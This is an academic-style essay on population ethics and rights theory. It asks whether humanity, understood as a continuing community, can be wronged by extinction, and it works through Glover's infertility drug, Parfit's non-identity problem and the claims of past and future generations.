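# Whether Humanity as a Whole Can Hold Moral Claims Against Existential Risk

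## Wrongs with a victim and losses without one

Human extinction would end the lives of everyone alive at the time, and nobody would come after them. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of later people is bad in itself, and those who think it is disagree about why. The dispute involves both the theory of rights, which concerns what people owe to one another, and population ethics, which concerns acts that affect how many people will exist and who they will be. Both branches of moral philosophy deal mostly with individuals. A less familiar suggestion is that humanity, understood as a community that continues while its members change, has its own moral claim against anyone ending it.

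Jonathan Glover, a British philosopher, described a case in *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977) that separates the absence of later people from the other bad things about extinction. Everyone now alive could take a drug that would make them infertile and so content that they would not mind having no children. Suppose they all take it, live happy lives and die of old age. The drug kills nobody and makes nobody unhappy, yet many people, Glover among them, think something would be wrong.

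Derek Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, discussed a similar case. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but the method leaves them unable to have children, and everyone chooses it. Parfit thought this choice would probably make things very much worse, even though the last generation would gain a great deal in return for ending human history. Neither case is realistic. An actual last generation would grow old with nobody younger to staff its hospitals or grow its food, and many of its members would grieve. Glover stipulated that none of this happens, so if the choice in his case still seems wrong, something other than these harms must make it wrong.

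### Claims and directed duties

Whether the last generation wrongs anyone depends on what wronging is. The usual vocabulary goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her. A child has a claim against everyone not to be abused, and that claim doesn't depend on any agreement. A duty owed to someone in particular is a directed duty, and anything that can be owed such a duty is a claim-bearer.

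Many duties are undirected, meaning that they are not owed to anyone. Rich people may have a duty to give some of their money to charity, but no particular poor person can say that the money was due to her. A rich person who gives nothing may act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular. When somebody breaks a directed duty, which is owed to someone, there is a victim, and other things being equal the wrongdoer owes that victim an apology and compensation. Most writers on rights therefore treat wronging someone and breaking a duty to them as the same thing. Nicolas Cornell disagrees, arguing that a liar can wrong an eavesdropper who is harmed by acting on the lie, although the liar never owed the eavesdropper the truth.

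The holder of a claim can usually waive it, as a neighbour who invites you in waives his claim that you keep off his land. The living surely have claims against one another not to be sterilised, but people who knowingly and freely take Glover's drug have waived them. It is hard to see why this claim would be impossible to waive, as many people think the claim against enslavement is, since people often give up their fertility and wrong nobody by doing so.

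Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to hold a claim. On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. For example, someone who has received a promise can insist on it or let it go. This implies that infants and animals have no rights, which most people find hard to accept. On the interest theory, a right serves its holder's interests, so infants and animals can have rights. Neither theory easily gives rights to people who will never exist, because they have no will to exercise and no life that could go better or worse. To hold a claim, humanity would apparently need something that functions as a will or as well-being, and it isn't obvious that it has either.

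*Responsibilities that Do Not Derive from Rights* (2008) recounts an example from Joseph Raz, a prominent interest theorist, about someone who owns a Van Gogh. She has a right to dispose of the painting as she pleases, and although many people would enjoy seeing it, none of them has a right that she keep it. Raz held that she nevertheless has a duty not to destroy it, and that she owes this duty to no one. The duty concerns the painting, but she doesn't owe it to the painting, which cannot be wronged. If Raz is right, an act can be wrong without having a victim.

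### Complaints and complainants

Many people are suspicious of that last thought because they think that if an act is wrong, somebody must have grounds to complain of it. Parfit called this the No Complainants Claim, which holds that an act is wrong only if there is or will be someone whom it wrongs. He allowed that people can have a complaint without ending up worse off, and thought some of the clearest examples involve wronging people who have already died.

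Serious moral theories support this claim. According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose we add that a person can reasonably reject a principle only if its acceptance would be in some way worse for that person. Then it seems that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that permits Glover's drug. The living are content with it, and the people who would otherwise have come later will never exist, so it can't be worse for them. As Parfit put it on the contractualist's behalf, "we can't owe anything to people who never exist." Parfit (1987) had made similar remarks about the moral theories of David Gauthier, Gilbert Harman and several others in an earlier exchange with James Sterba, so the result is not unique to Scanlon's theory.

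Parfit resisted the conclusion. He pointed out that Scanlon does not take his theory to cover all of morality. He also observed that anyone who wants only to avoid giving people grounds for complaint can succeed by doing nothing, whereas creating people with good lives gives actual people a reason to be grateful. The second observation seems to fall short, because it supports the view that creating happy people is good, but the No Complainants Claim is about when acts are wrong. Someone can accept that a gift would have been good without thinking it was wrong to withhold it. Parfit wrote that he would return to the claim, but he died in January 2017 before doing so, leaving the essay unfinished.

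Raz's painting is a more direct difficulty. If the owner would act wrongly in burning the Van Gogh, then the No Complainants Claim is false as a claim about all wrongdoing. Its defenders can restrict it to what people owe to one another, but they can then infer only that the last generation wrongs no one, which leaves open whether it acts wrongly in some other way.

The No Complainants Claim is easy to confuse with the person-affecting restriction, the principle that an act can be bad or wrong only if it is bad for, or wrongs, some person who exists or will exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Parfit's short version: "what is bad must be bad for someone." The restriction is broader because it applies to badness as well as wrongness. Someone who accepts only the No Complainants Claim can still say that the world after Glover's drug is much worse,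 though nobody acted wrongly in bringing it about. The person-affecting restriction rules out that judgment unless the outcome is worse for some person or wrongs them.

The restriction is appealing partly because it seems to explain two common beliefs about having children. One is that nobody has to create a person merely because that person would be happy, and the other is that people have a duty not to create a person who would be miserable. Pummer discusses this pair of beliefs as the Procreation Asymmetry in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*.

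### The non-identity problem

The best-known objection to the person-affecting restriction, from Parfit's *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), begins with the claim that if your parents had conceived a child at a different time, that child would not have been you. Large policies change who meets whom and when couples conceive, and these effects spread. After a few centuries, two different policies would lead to entirely different sets of people.

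Now consider an example of the non-identity problem. A community chooses the cheaper of two energy policies, which increases global warming. Some centuries later, the resulting floods, droughts and heat waves kill many people and lower the quality of life of many more, though all of them still have lives worth living. If the community had paid for the cleaner policy, none of these people would have existed, and different people would have lived much better lives. So the cheap policy isn't worse for the people it kills, or for anyone else who lives later. If an act has to be worse for someone to be wrong, the community did nothing wrong, which most people who think about the case find very hard to believe.

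Parfit responded that it makes no moral difference whether such effects are worse for particular people. Others think there are moral reasons against the cheap policy, but weaker ones than if it had made its victims worse off. Still others say that the policy wrongs the people who drown, perhaps by violating their rights, even though they owe their existence to it. Parfit thought this last reply could not solve the problem in general, but its defenders can at least identify who is wronged, since the people in the flood exist and can complain.

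Glover's last generation leaves no one behind, so no later person is worse off or has had their rights violated. A reply that finds victims among the people a bad policy brings into existence therefore does not apply to extinction.

Accounts that do without victims also have a gap. In 1984 Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would exist in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those who exist have a lower quality of life. That principle counts against the cheap energy policy (assuming the numbers come out equal) even if nobody has a complaint. It does not cover extinction, which involves comparing very many people with none. Parfit later adopted a broader principle that covers both cases. On this principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, and coming to exist with a good life counts as a benefit. But the principle ranks outcomes without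 establishing that anybody had a claim to the better one.

### The further loss

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord means the range of futures still open to humanity, including things that people have not yet invented the means to achieve and that no single generation could reach. A permanent collapse of civilisation would count, and so would a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. People would still be alive in those cases, and some of them may have claims, though the non-identity problem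 makes it hard to say what they can complain of.

Potential in this sense means what humanity could do, with no guarantee that humanity would use it well. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that a pessimist could agree with Ord about how good the future might be and still expect it to go badly. An existential catastrophe destroys the chance of a good future, however likely that future was.

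How much of the badness of extinction lies in the loss of that chance? Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a comparison of three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and a war that kills 99% of people, or the one between that war and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and the war that kills everyone would kill another 80 million. If only deaths mattered, the first difference would be 99 times as large as the second. Parfit believed the second was much greater, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and all of later history would still be possible. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that some 500 trillion people might live if humanity lasted another ten million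 years, which is more than six million people for each of the 80 million survivors.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put versions of Parfit's question to British and American participants in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Unlike Parfit, most participants did not regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. More of them did when the extinction involved less direct harm, or when the researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences. The common answer may therefore depend a good deal on how vivid billions of deaths are, and it is weak evidence that people think the other losses from extinction don't matter.

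The philosopher Émile Torres separates two things that are combined in Parfit's war example: going extinct, which is the process and whatever death and suffering it involves, and being extinct, which is the state afterward in which there are no people. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes equivalence views, on which extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens, from further-loss views, on which being extinct is also bad. On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct would be an improvement. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, thinks it would be better if there were no more people.

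Mogensen gives a reason for taking a further loss seriously. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time, and the key difference survival makes seems to be that others will outlive them. In Glover's case, that is nearly the only difference. Someone who holds an equivalence view should think that the drug does no harm at all, and anyone who can't believe this has a loss to explain.

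One explanation appeals to the claims of persons, but the living have waived theirs, and on the usual view people who never exist have none. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) question that view in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard also argue that a last generation would wrong its forebears, who made sacrifices for the good of posterity.

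Another possibility is that the people who take the drug wrong humanity itself. People often talk about humanity as if it were what Finneron-Burns's *'Humanity'* calls "some corporate entity, independent of its constituent parts," and if a company can have claims that its employees don't have, perhaps humanity can too. On this view, the victim would already exist when people took the drug, so even someone who thinks every wrong needs a victim could object. It is also unclear whether the people alive at one time could waive such a claim on humanity's behalf.

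Perhaps nobody has a claim, and the loss is like the burning of the Van Gogh. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) examines two versions of this thought: that there is reason to increase the number of happy lives, and that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake. On either version, the last generation could act wrongly without wronging anyone. An explanation with a victim and one without can both be true. Someone who burns a borrowed painting wrongs the lender and also destroys something valuable, which remains lost even if the lender forgives them.

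## How far the claims of past, present and future people reach

If the claims of individual people can explain what is lost when humanity ends, there is no need to suppose that humanity has claims of its own. Besides the living, people who died long ago may have claims on their successors, and people not yet born may have claims on those alive now.

### The people alive at the end

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses Scanlon's contractualism to assess four reasons for thinking extinction wrong. It would prevent a great many people from being born. It would end civilisation and, as far as anyone knows, rational life. It would bring pain and early death to people who exist. It would also cause them grief and other psychological harm. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two reasons, which concern harm to existing people.

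The end of civilisation is excluded because, as Beard and Kaczmarek explain, Scanlon lets people reject a principle only for the reasons of individuals, not because of impersonal values. The unborn are excluded for much the reason Parfit gave on the contractualist's behalf, though Finneron-Burns puts it in terms of burdens. Wronging people involves failing to consider their interests, and she thinks that people who are never created bear no burden that could count against a principle that permits not creating them.

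On Finneron-Burns's account, a war that kills everyone is a terrible wrong, but the same kind of wrong as a war that leaves survivors. In Parfit's comparison, killing the last 1% would also wrong those people and add the misery of knowing that nobody will follow, but it would not wrong anyone else. The account gives no objection to Glover's drug either, since the drug hurts nobody.

The psychological harm cannot easily support a strong moral claim. Some people would grieve at the end of humanity because they believe it is terrible in itself. A contractualist can count their grief as a burden without sharing that belief, but then the wrong is only as large as the grief, and anything that eased the grief would also reduce the wrong.

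Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argued that the living have a larger stake in what happens after they die. By "afterlife" he meant other people's ordinary lives after one's own death. In one of his cases, you know that you will die of natural causes and that a meteor strike will destroy all human life thirty days later. In another, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, all humans have become infertile. According to the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike*, Scheffler predicted that people in either situation would feel "profound dismay" and that the projects they had valued would cease to matter to them.

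Someone might understandably give up on cancer research if the patients who could benefit will never exist. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists political activism, institution-building and protecting the environment among the other activities at risk. It says Scheffler thought the damage might extend to art, philosophy and even the pleasures of food and sex. In the infertility case nobody dies early, so fear of death and grief for friends can't explain the dismay. Scheffler concluded that in some respects the existence of later strangers matters more to us than our own survival. People live fairly confident lives while knowing that they and everyone they love will die, but he thought they couldn't if they knew nobody would live after them.

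This is a prediction about attitudes, and Scheffler had no experiment to support it. Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that the damage would spread so far. Frankfurt thought that people could go on valuing whatever they value for its own sake, as someone may enjoy playing a sonata without caring whether anyone will play it later. Even if they are right, many projects do depend on successors, and that seems enough to give the living an additional claim. Suppose someone secretly arranges for all human life to end a month after the last person now alive has died. A medical researcher who never learns of this will feel no dismay, but much of the good she worked for will never come about. If that makes her life go worse, the plotter has wronged her without causing her any distress. (Scheffler's conjecture alone doesn't establish this, since it concerns how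 people would react if they knew.)

But the claim weakens the further off extinction is. Scheffler discussed the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The joke works because hardly anyone's projects depend on what happens in billions of years. Few depend on what happens in 10,000 years either, so people alive today would lose little from an extinction that far off.

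Scheffler's argument also does not show that Glover's last generation wrongs anyone. The drug prevents the dismay. Even if people's work still loses some of its value, the people who bear that loss are the ones who chose the drug, and they can waive their claims against one another.

### People who might live later

Beard and Kaczmarek broadly agree with Finneron-Burns about the living, but they think her argument starts from people's interests and then leaves some out by considering only burdens. People also have an interest in receiving benefits, and someone can neglect that interest without burdening anyone.

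The suggestion depends on Parfit's distinction between what is good for a person and what is better for her. Consider a woman with a happy life whose parents nearly decided against having children. Her life is good for her, but it isn't better for her than never existing, because if she had never existed, nothing would have been good, bad or neutral for her. Parfit thought that her parents nevertheless benefited her by having her. Beard and Kaczmarek add that if they had decided otherwise, they would have failed to do something good for her, and that this could wrong her even though it would not have been worse for her. We can identify the interest her parents would be ignoring by looking at the outcome in which she exists and is glad to be alive.

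Other philosophers reach claims of this kind by treating never existing as equal in value to having a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Not being created is then worse for people who would have been happy. Finneron-Burns objects that almost everything anyone does prevents some possible person from existing, so this view would make even basic everyday activities wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek accept this objection, but avoid a similar result for their own view by giving existing people's claims to be better off priority over possible people's claims to exist. So a good life might be an enormous benefit and still not outweigh a much smaller benefit to someone who already exists.

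Finneron-Burns's second argument, which she takes from Rivka Weinberg, is that a person has to exist to have any interests, so existing cannot itself be one of them. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that this would also rule out claims against being created. Yet most people think it would wrong a child to create it knowing that its life would be nothing but agony, and the child's complaint would be about the kind of life it had. If a terrible life can ground a claim against being created, Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason in principle why a good one couldn't ground a claim in favour of it.

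The two cases differ in a way that may matter to a contractualist. If the parents of the miserable child break their duty, the child exists and can complain. If there were a duty to create a happy child, the child would exist only if its parents had kept that duty, so nobody could ever complain that it had been broken. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that their arguments would not force an unwilling contractualist to change her mind. They say only that contractualists are free to recognise such claims, which seems right, but it is still hard to see how there can be a claim that nobody could ever be in a position to press.

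Even if possible people have claims to exist, it is doubtful that these claims explain what is distinctive about extinction. Scanlon's contractualism compares individuals' objections one at a time, so a possible person's complaint against the last generation is no stronger than that of a child whom one couple decides not to have. If the couple's reasons justify their decision, each member of the last generation can justify not having children in the same way, even if trillions of possible people could complain. If complaints can instead be added together, then unless existing people have absolute priority, the claims of Sagan's 500 trillion possible people would far outweigh those of the eight billion people alive now, which the priority was supposed to prevent.

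### Duties to whoever comes along

Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, defends claims for future people that do not include a claim to exist. He begins with another of Parfit's cases, in which a community buries nuclear waste to have a slightly higher standard of living over the next century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people die of an incurable disease at about forty. As with the cheap energy policy, the victims have lives worth living and owe their existence to the choice.

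Kumar compares the community to a driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The driver hits nobody, but he wrongs them both by exposing them to a danger he had no good reason to create. Whether someone has wronged you depends on how they took your interests into account, so they can wrong you without harming you.

Kumar then points out that a person always faces a risk as someone who fits some description. To estimate your chance of going bald before fifty, you would look at how many men of your age and background do. It makes no difference which of the people fitting that description you are. In another example, doctors tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a risk of severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Kumar thinks they put their child at risk, although at the time there was no fact about which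 child that would be. In the same way, the community that buries the waste owes something to whoever will live near it, and it wrongs each individual who later fits that description.

It matters to Kumar that the community owes this *to* those people. People usually put the duties they owe one another ahead of their other reasons for acting. If duties to the living were owed to someone and duties about the future were not, people could easily conclude that jobs today should come before preventing climate change.

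*Navigating Nonidentity* calls this the types-of-persons approach. Katz agrees that someone deciding what is permissible should ignore the fact that different choices would produce different people, but he denies that this shows who has been wronged. In his view, that depends on the reasons of the actual person who results, and a person who owes her life to the buried waste may have no reason to object to it. Kumar answers that people can blame those who made a decision even if they cannot regret the decision itself. The victims can be glad to exist and still resent the community's disregard for whoever would come later.

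If Kumar is right, he can explain how causing extinction in the remote future wrongs people, an explanation Scheffler lacks. Suppose a government starts a process today that will kill everyone alive in 10,000 years. Those people will exist and will fit a description the government could have had in mind, so it will have wronged every one of them. But on his view, people who would have been born after the catastrophe have no claim, because Kumar assumes that the interests people have under a description do not include an interest in existing.

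He also considers what would follow if the waste were buried and nobody turned out to live in the further future. Choosing the policy would still have been wrong, he says, but it would not have wronged anyone. This case of wrongdoing without a victim does not give grounds to condemn Glover's drug. The waste policy is wrong because people generally have an interest in not dying at forty, and the drug doesn't threaten any interest of that kind.

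Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, goes further, arguing that future people already have claims. He calls them "expected persons", persons sufficiently likely to exist. Floris thinks that if people today decide to ignore climate change, they wrong the people of the distant future at the time of that decision, even if a later generation happens to fix the problem. These claims are weaker than those of present people, because being expected to become a person matters only because being a person does. A grave interest of future people can still outweigh a trivial interest of present ones.

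The idea of an expected person is hard to apply to extinction. Billions of future people are very likely to exist until someone launches a war that will kill everyone, after which none are. If their likelihood before the launch counts, the war wrongs billions who will never live, and this would be the closest that individual claims come to capturing the whole loss. Floris, however, distinguishes expected persons from merely possible ones, a group that includes people who might exist but won't, and the war turns expected persons into merely possible ones. The rights he lists for future people, such as a right to a sustainable environment, also concern the conditions they will live in and do not include a right to be born.

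### Debts to the dead

The living can waive their own claims but not anyone else's. That gives some importance to Kaczmarek and Beard's suggestion, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, that a last generation would wrong its forebears. In the paper's central example, a man called Jeff needs a liver transplant. Michael, a stranger, donates part of his liver, which shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people feel that Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting the sacrifice.

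Kaczmarek and Beard generalise from this in their Unfinished Business Account. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice beyond her duty, and reasonably judges that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good. If the beneficiary then fails to promote that good, he wrongs her. Many people in the past made sacrifices for posterity. Humanity's survival would make those sacrifices more worthwhile, so people today owe it to them to prevent extinction.

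Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replied that it is unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice involves. If it means realising every possible benefit, the demand seems endless. If it means realising only some of them, earlier generations' sacrifices may already have produced enough. She also denied that squandering a gift betrays the giver's trust, because she thinks trust needs a prior agreement. If you give your neighbours a million dollars hoping they will start a college fund for their children, and they remodel their kitchen instead, you may be disappointed, but she thinks they have not betrayed you.

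Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray your trust but may be justified in doing so. They argue that your sacrifice, rather than your wishes in themselves, gives the neighbours a reason to make good use of the money, though the neighbours may have strong reasons of their own not to. They also think a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and can always become more so. Whether anyone has a duty to make it more worthwhile depends on how much difference they would make and how much they would have to give up. On their account, nobody has to accept a greater sacrifice than the original one, and the duty should be broadly in line with people's long-term interests and their conception of a good life.

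This reply keeps the account from making endless demands, but the limits it sets matter a good deal to how strong the claims against ending humanity are. In Glover's case, many of the people deciding whether to take the drug presumably want children, and having them would suit their lives, so the debt to their forebears could be decisive. That debt would carry much less weight for people who had never wanted children and would have to rearrange their whole lives to raise them.

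Finneron-Burns's other criticism is that the argument assumes, without support, that existing can benefit a person. Michael's sacrifice was supposed to benefit Jeff, who was already alive. If humanity's survival makes past sacrifices more worthwhile, it must benefit somebody too, and the obvious candidates are future people, who would benefit by being born. Kaczmarek and Beard admit to assuming that a good life is good for the person who has it. They point out that people are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officers who disobeyed orders during false alarms and may have prevented a nuclear war. Many of these grateful people would never have been born if the war had happened, and their gratitude is hard to make sense of if existing can't be a benefit.

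On their view, the duty is owed entirely to the dead, and the happiness of later people matters because it makes what the dead gave up more worthwhile. They don't claim that such benefits give anyone a reason to create people for those people's own sake. The argument is an ingenious way to satisfy someone who thinks every wrong needs a complainant, provided the dead can have complaints.

Appealing to debts to the dead also makes the wrongness of ending humanity depend on a historical accident. If a first generation of human beings, with no ancestors, were offered Glover's drug, taking it would not violate any debt, because nobody would have sacrificed anything for them. Yet if something seems wrong when a later generation takes the drug, much the same thing seems wrong here. Real ancestors also had different aims. A soldier who died to free his own city may have got everything he hoped for,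 while others gave their lives for empires that nobody should want to continue. Debts to the dead probably do make some extinctions worse, but a great deal would be lost even if there were no such debts.

### From parents to children

Parents and children are alive together, so it is much less puzzling how one could owe something to the other. Some philosophers have tried to use this relationship to explain obligations to people in the distant future. The economist Richard Howarth described such a "chain of obligation" in a 1992 article.

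If today's adults are the first generation and their children the second, the first owes the second a decent start in life. A decent start includes being able to meet one's own duties, and the second generation's duties will include giving the third a decent start. The first generation therefore wrongs the second if it does anything that would make this impossible. The second generation likewise owes the third the ability to provide for the fourth, and the reasoning can repeat indefinitely. If a generation lasts 25 years, covering 10,000 years takes 400 steps.

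The argument avoids much of the non-identity problem, because once children exist, their existence doesn't depend on what their parents do next. It can also deal with dangers that skip generations. Buried radioactive waste that will be harmless for three centuries doesn't hurt the second generation, but it leaves them either to pay for making it safe or to pass on a danger they can't remove. However, the first generation owes this duty to the second, not to the people who will eventually die of the radiation. Floris cites Tim Meijers's analysis, which holds that these "zipper arguments" justify duties regarding future people but not duties to them.

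A chain of duties from each generation to the next does not rule out one generation agreeing to be the last. Each generation owes the next a decent start only if there is a next generation, so a generation without children meets this duty trivially. Earlier generations met theirs by handing on a habitable world, and the last generation has nobody to hand it on to.

Anca Gheaus offers a partial solution in *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations* (2016). She argues that people have a strong interest in raising children and therefore a right to conditions in which they can do it well. Parents would wrong their children by leaving them a world in which nobody could raise a family. This argument rules out forcing a generation to be the last, but it doesn't rule out a generation choosing to be the last, since people may decline to exercise a right. The choice would have to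 be unanimous, though. If even a few young people wanted children, they might have a claim to others' help in sustaining the schools and hospitals those children would need.

Another way to strengthen the connection between generations is to think of them as members of one community, as the Israeli political theorist Avner de-Shalit did in *Why Posterity Matters* (1995). He argued that people's communities partly make them who they are, and that these communities include past and future members. In his view, a community holds together over time because its members share a culture and enough moral common ground to argue with one another about how to live. Members have duties of justice to later members for much the same reasons they have duties to fellow citizens.

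De-Shalit accepted, however, that these duties fade as communities change and later people's values grow more distant from those of people today. People today may owe remote generations only the basic consideration due to any human being. That is enough to object to poisoning people in 10,000 years, but the same objection applies to poisoning any stranger, and de-Shalit's account adds nothing to it. Since the duties are to future members of the community, a generation that has no successors doesn't violate them.

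The philosopher Janna Thompson put more weight on the past in *Intergenerational Justice* (2009). On her account, people have interests that outlast their lives, such as wanting their successors to respect their wills, keep the treaties they signed and look after things they cared about. Anyone who makes such demands on later people has to accept that earlier people could make similar demands on them. The dead therefore have a claim within a continuing political community, even if they didn't make the great sacrifices that Kaczmarek and Beard's account requires.

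Thompson's argument would presumably apply to a final generation that inherited institutions its predecessors hoped would last. But the argument is weakest for that generation, because it relies on people wanting something from their successors, and people who have decided to have no successors want nothing from them. Perhaps fairness still requires them to continue the community in return for the benefits they received from it. Anyone defending that duty would then have to explain how much childbearing it can require, and an individual's claim to decide whether to have children is among the strongest claims there are.

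The table shows how the accounts differ on who would be wronged in four scenarios where humanity ends. A war might kill everyone this year, everyone might take Glover's drug, someone might start a process today that kills everyone in 10,000 years, or everyone might decide, without any drug, not to have children.

| Source of the claim | Violent extinction now | Glover's drug | Extinction in 10,000 years | Unanimous childlessness |
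|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burdens on people who exist | Everyone killed | Nobody | The people killed then, if the non-identity problem has an answer | Nobody, if all accept a hard old age |
| Projects that need successors | The living | Nobody, since the living waive the claim | Hardly anyone alive today | Nobody, since the living waive the claim |
| Claims to come into existence | People who would have been born | People who would have been born | People who would have been born afterwards | People who would have been born, though the claims of the living may outweigh theirs |
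| Duties owed under a description | Everyone killed | Nobody | The people killed then | Nobody |
| Sacrifices of forebears | The dead who made them | The dead who made them | The dead who made them, but less seriously | Perhaps the dead, if having children would not cost too much |
| Chain from parents to children | Children alive now | Nobody | Children alive now | Nobody |
| Community across generations | Living members, and perhaps dead ones | Perhaps dead members | The people killed then, as human beings more than as members | Perhaps dead members |

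## What the word "humanity" picks out

Anyone who thinks that Glover's last generation wrongs humanity has to say what humanity is. If you owe money to a small company, you have to tell the company apart from its owner and employees, because paying one of them is not the same as paying the company. You also need some idea of which changes the company can survive. You still owe it the money if it changes its name and replaces its whole staff, but you owe nothing to a new company that moves into the same office.

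For humanity to hold a claim, it would also have to be distinct from other possible holders, such as the people alive today, and there would have to be a difference between humanity continuing and humanity ending. The complaint against the last generation is that it ends humanity, so nobody can assess it without knowing what would count as an end.

The word "humanity" could refer to at least five things:

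- everyone now alive
- everyone who ever lives, including the dead and people not yet born
- the biological species *Homo sapiens*
- a community that continues through time while its members change
- a set of capacities, such as reason and culture.

### Four test cases

In *‘Humanity’* (2024), Finneron-Burns describes three futures in which human beings still exist but humanity arguably doesn't. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman. They can meet their physical needs and have children, but the population will never recover. In the Stupid Virus, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. People survive physically but lose complex language, art and science. In Hell on Earth, everyone's life is wretched, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government.

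Johann Frick described a fourth case at the end of his 2017 paper. In it, human beings continue to exist, but in separate generations that each start from scratch and never learn about the earlier ones. Frick thought the species survives in this case but that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost."

Whether humanity has ended in these cases depends on what the word means:

| Meaning of "humanity" | Last Man Standing | The Stupid Virus | Hell on Earth | Frick's generations |
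|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive | No, if two people are enough | No | No | No, if the word covers whoever is alive at the time |
| Everyone who ever lives | No | No | No | No |
| The species | No | No | No | No |
| A continuing community | Not yet | Yes | No | Yes, after every generation |
| A set of capacities | No | Yes | No | No |

### Collections of people

According to Finneron-Burns, most people would probably define humanity as all living human beings, as the Cambridge English Dictionary does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli similarly takes "us" to mean the sum of me and each of you, not some further social object.

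About two people die and four are born every second. If "everyone now alive" means these particular people, all of them will be dead in about 120 years whatever anyone does, so they can hardly have a claim to exist for longer than that. Any claims they do have seem to be the claims of living individuals, who can waive them. If the phrase instead means whoever is alive at a given time, the people it covered in 1850 have all died and been replaced. The two groups have no members in common, so something other than membership has to make them count as the same humanity.

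Finneron-Burns worries instead that nobody can say how many people it takes to make up humanity, and she thinks this is evidence that the definition has little useful meaning. That seems too quick, since nobody can say how many trees make a forest either, yet loggers can destroy one. She herself compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the ones that die. The comparison also suggests that humanity is more than a collection, because a forest can be the same forest after every tree in it has been replaced.

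The collection of everyone who ever lives doesn't have this problem, since its membership never changes. It includes both Cleopatra and the last person who will ever be born. But for the same reason, extinction can't destroy it. More than 100 billion people have been born so far. If everyone now takes Glover's drug, those people will be everyone who ever lives. If nobody takes it, they will be part of a much larger collection. The smaller collection exists either way and loses no members, while the larger one never exists if people take the drug. So neither collection has grounds for a complaint, much as in the non-identity problem.

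Someone might reply that this is one collection that could have had more members, as an unfinished novel could have had more chapters. But chapters belong to the same novel because of how they are connected. If a connection between people likewise makes them part of one humanity, the claim would seem to belong to whatever that connection unites.

### Species and capacities

Descent connects the members of a species, so a species is easier to follow through time than a mere collection. But *Homo sapiens* survives in all four test cases. If the species has a claim to continue, releasing the Stupid Virus wouldn't violate it as long as infected people could still breed. The only victims would be the billions of individuals it wronged.

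A species can also end without any apparent loss. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage causes all our descendants to develop new inherited traits, and that future biologists correctly classify them as a new species. They still appreciate most of our culture, speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but it's hard to believe that anyone would have been deprived of anything. To deal with such cases, Sauchelli considers extending "us" to other organisms that are suitably related to *Homo sapiens*, perhaps partly because they have inherited its culture. Whether the descendants count as "us" would then depend not only on biology but also on whether they carry on what their ancestors were doing.

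Some writers give less weight to biology. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life originating on Earth, and Ord would count any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to, which might include machines. Frick thinks humanity is special because of capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and a sense of history. If humanity consists of capacities like these, it ends once the Stupid Virus has infected everyone. Finneron-Burns notes that this fits the view of people who care most about art, science and moral progress. They should think the virus no better than extinction, since it ends all three.

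But capacities are the wrong kind of thing to hold a claim. A teacher who lets a pupil's Latin lapse may wrong the pupil, but not the pupil's ability to read Latin. Capacities can also exist in many places at once. If there are creatures near another star who reason and make music, reason and music would survive the death of everyone on Earth. Bostrom's definition avoids this result only because it requires intelligent life to have originated on Earth, which is a fact about history, not a capacity. It seems more plausible that a claim-bearer needs to have such capacities.

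### A community that outlasts its members

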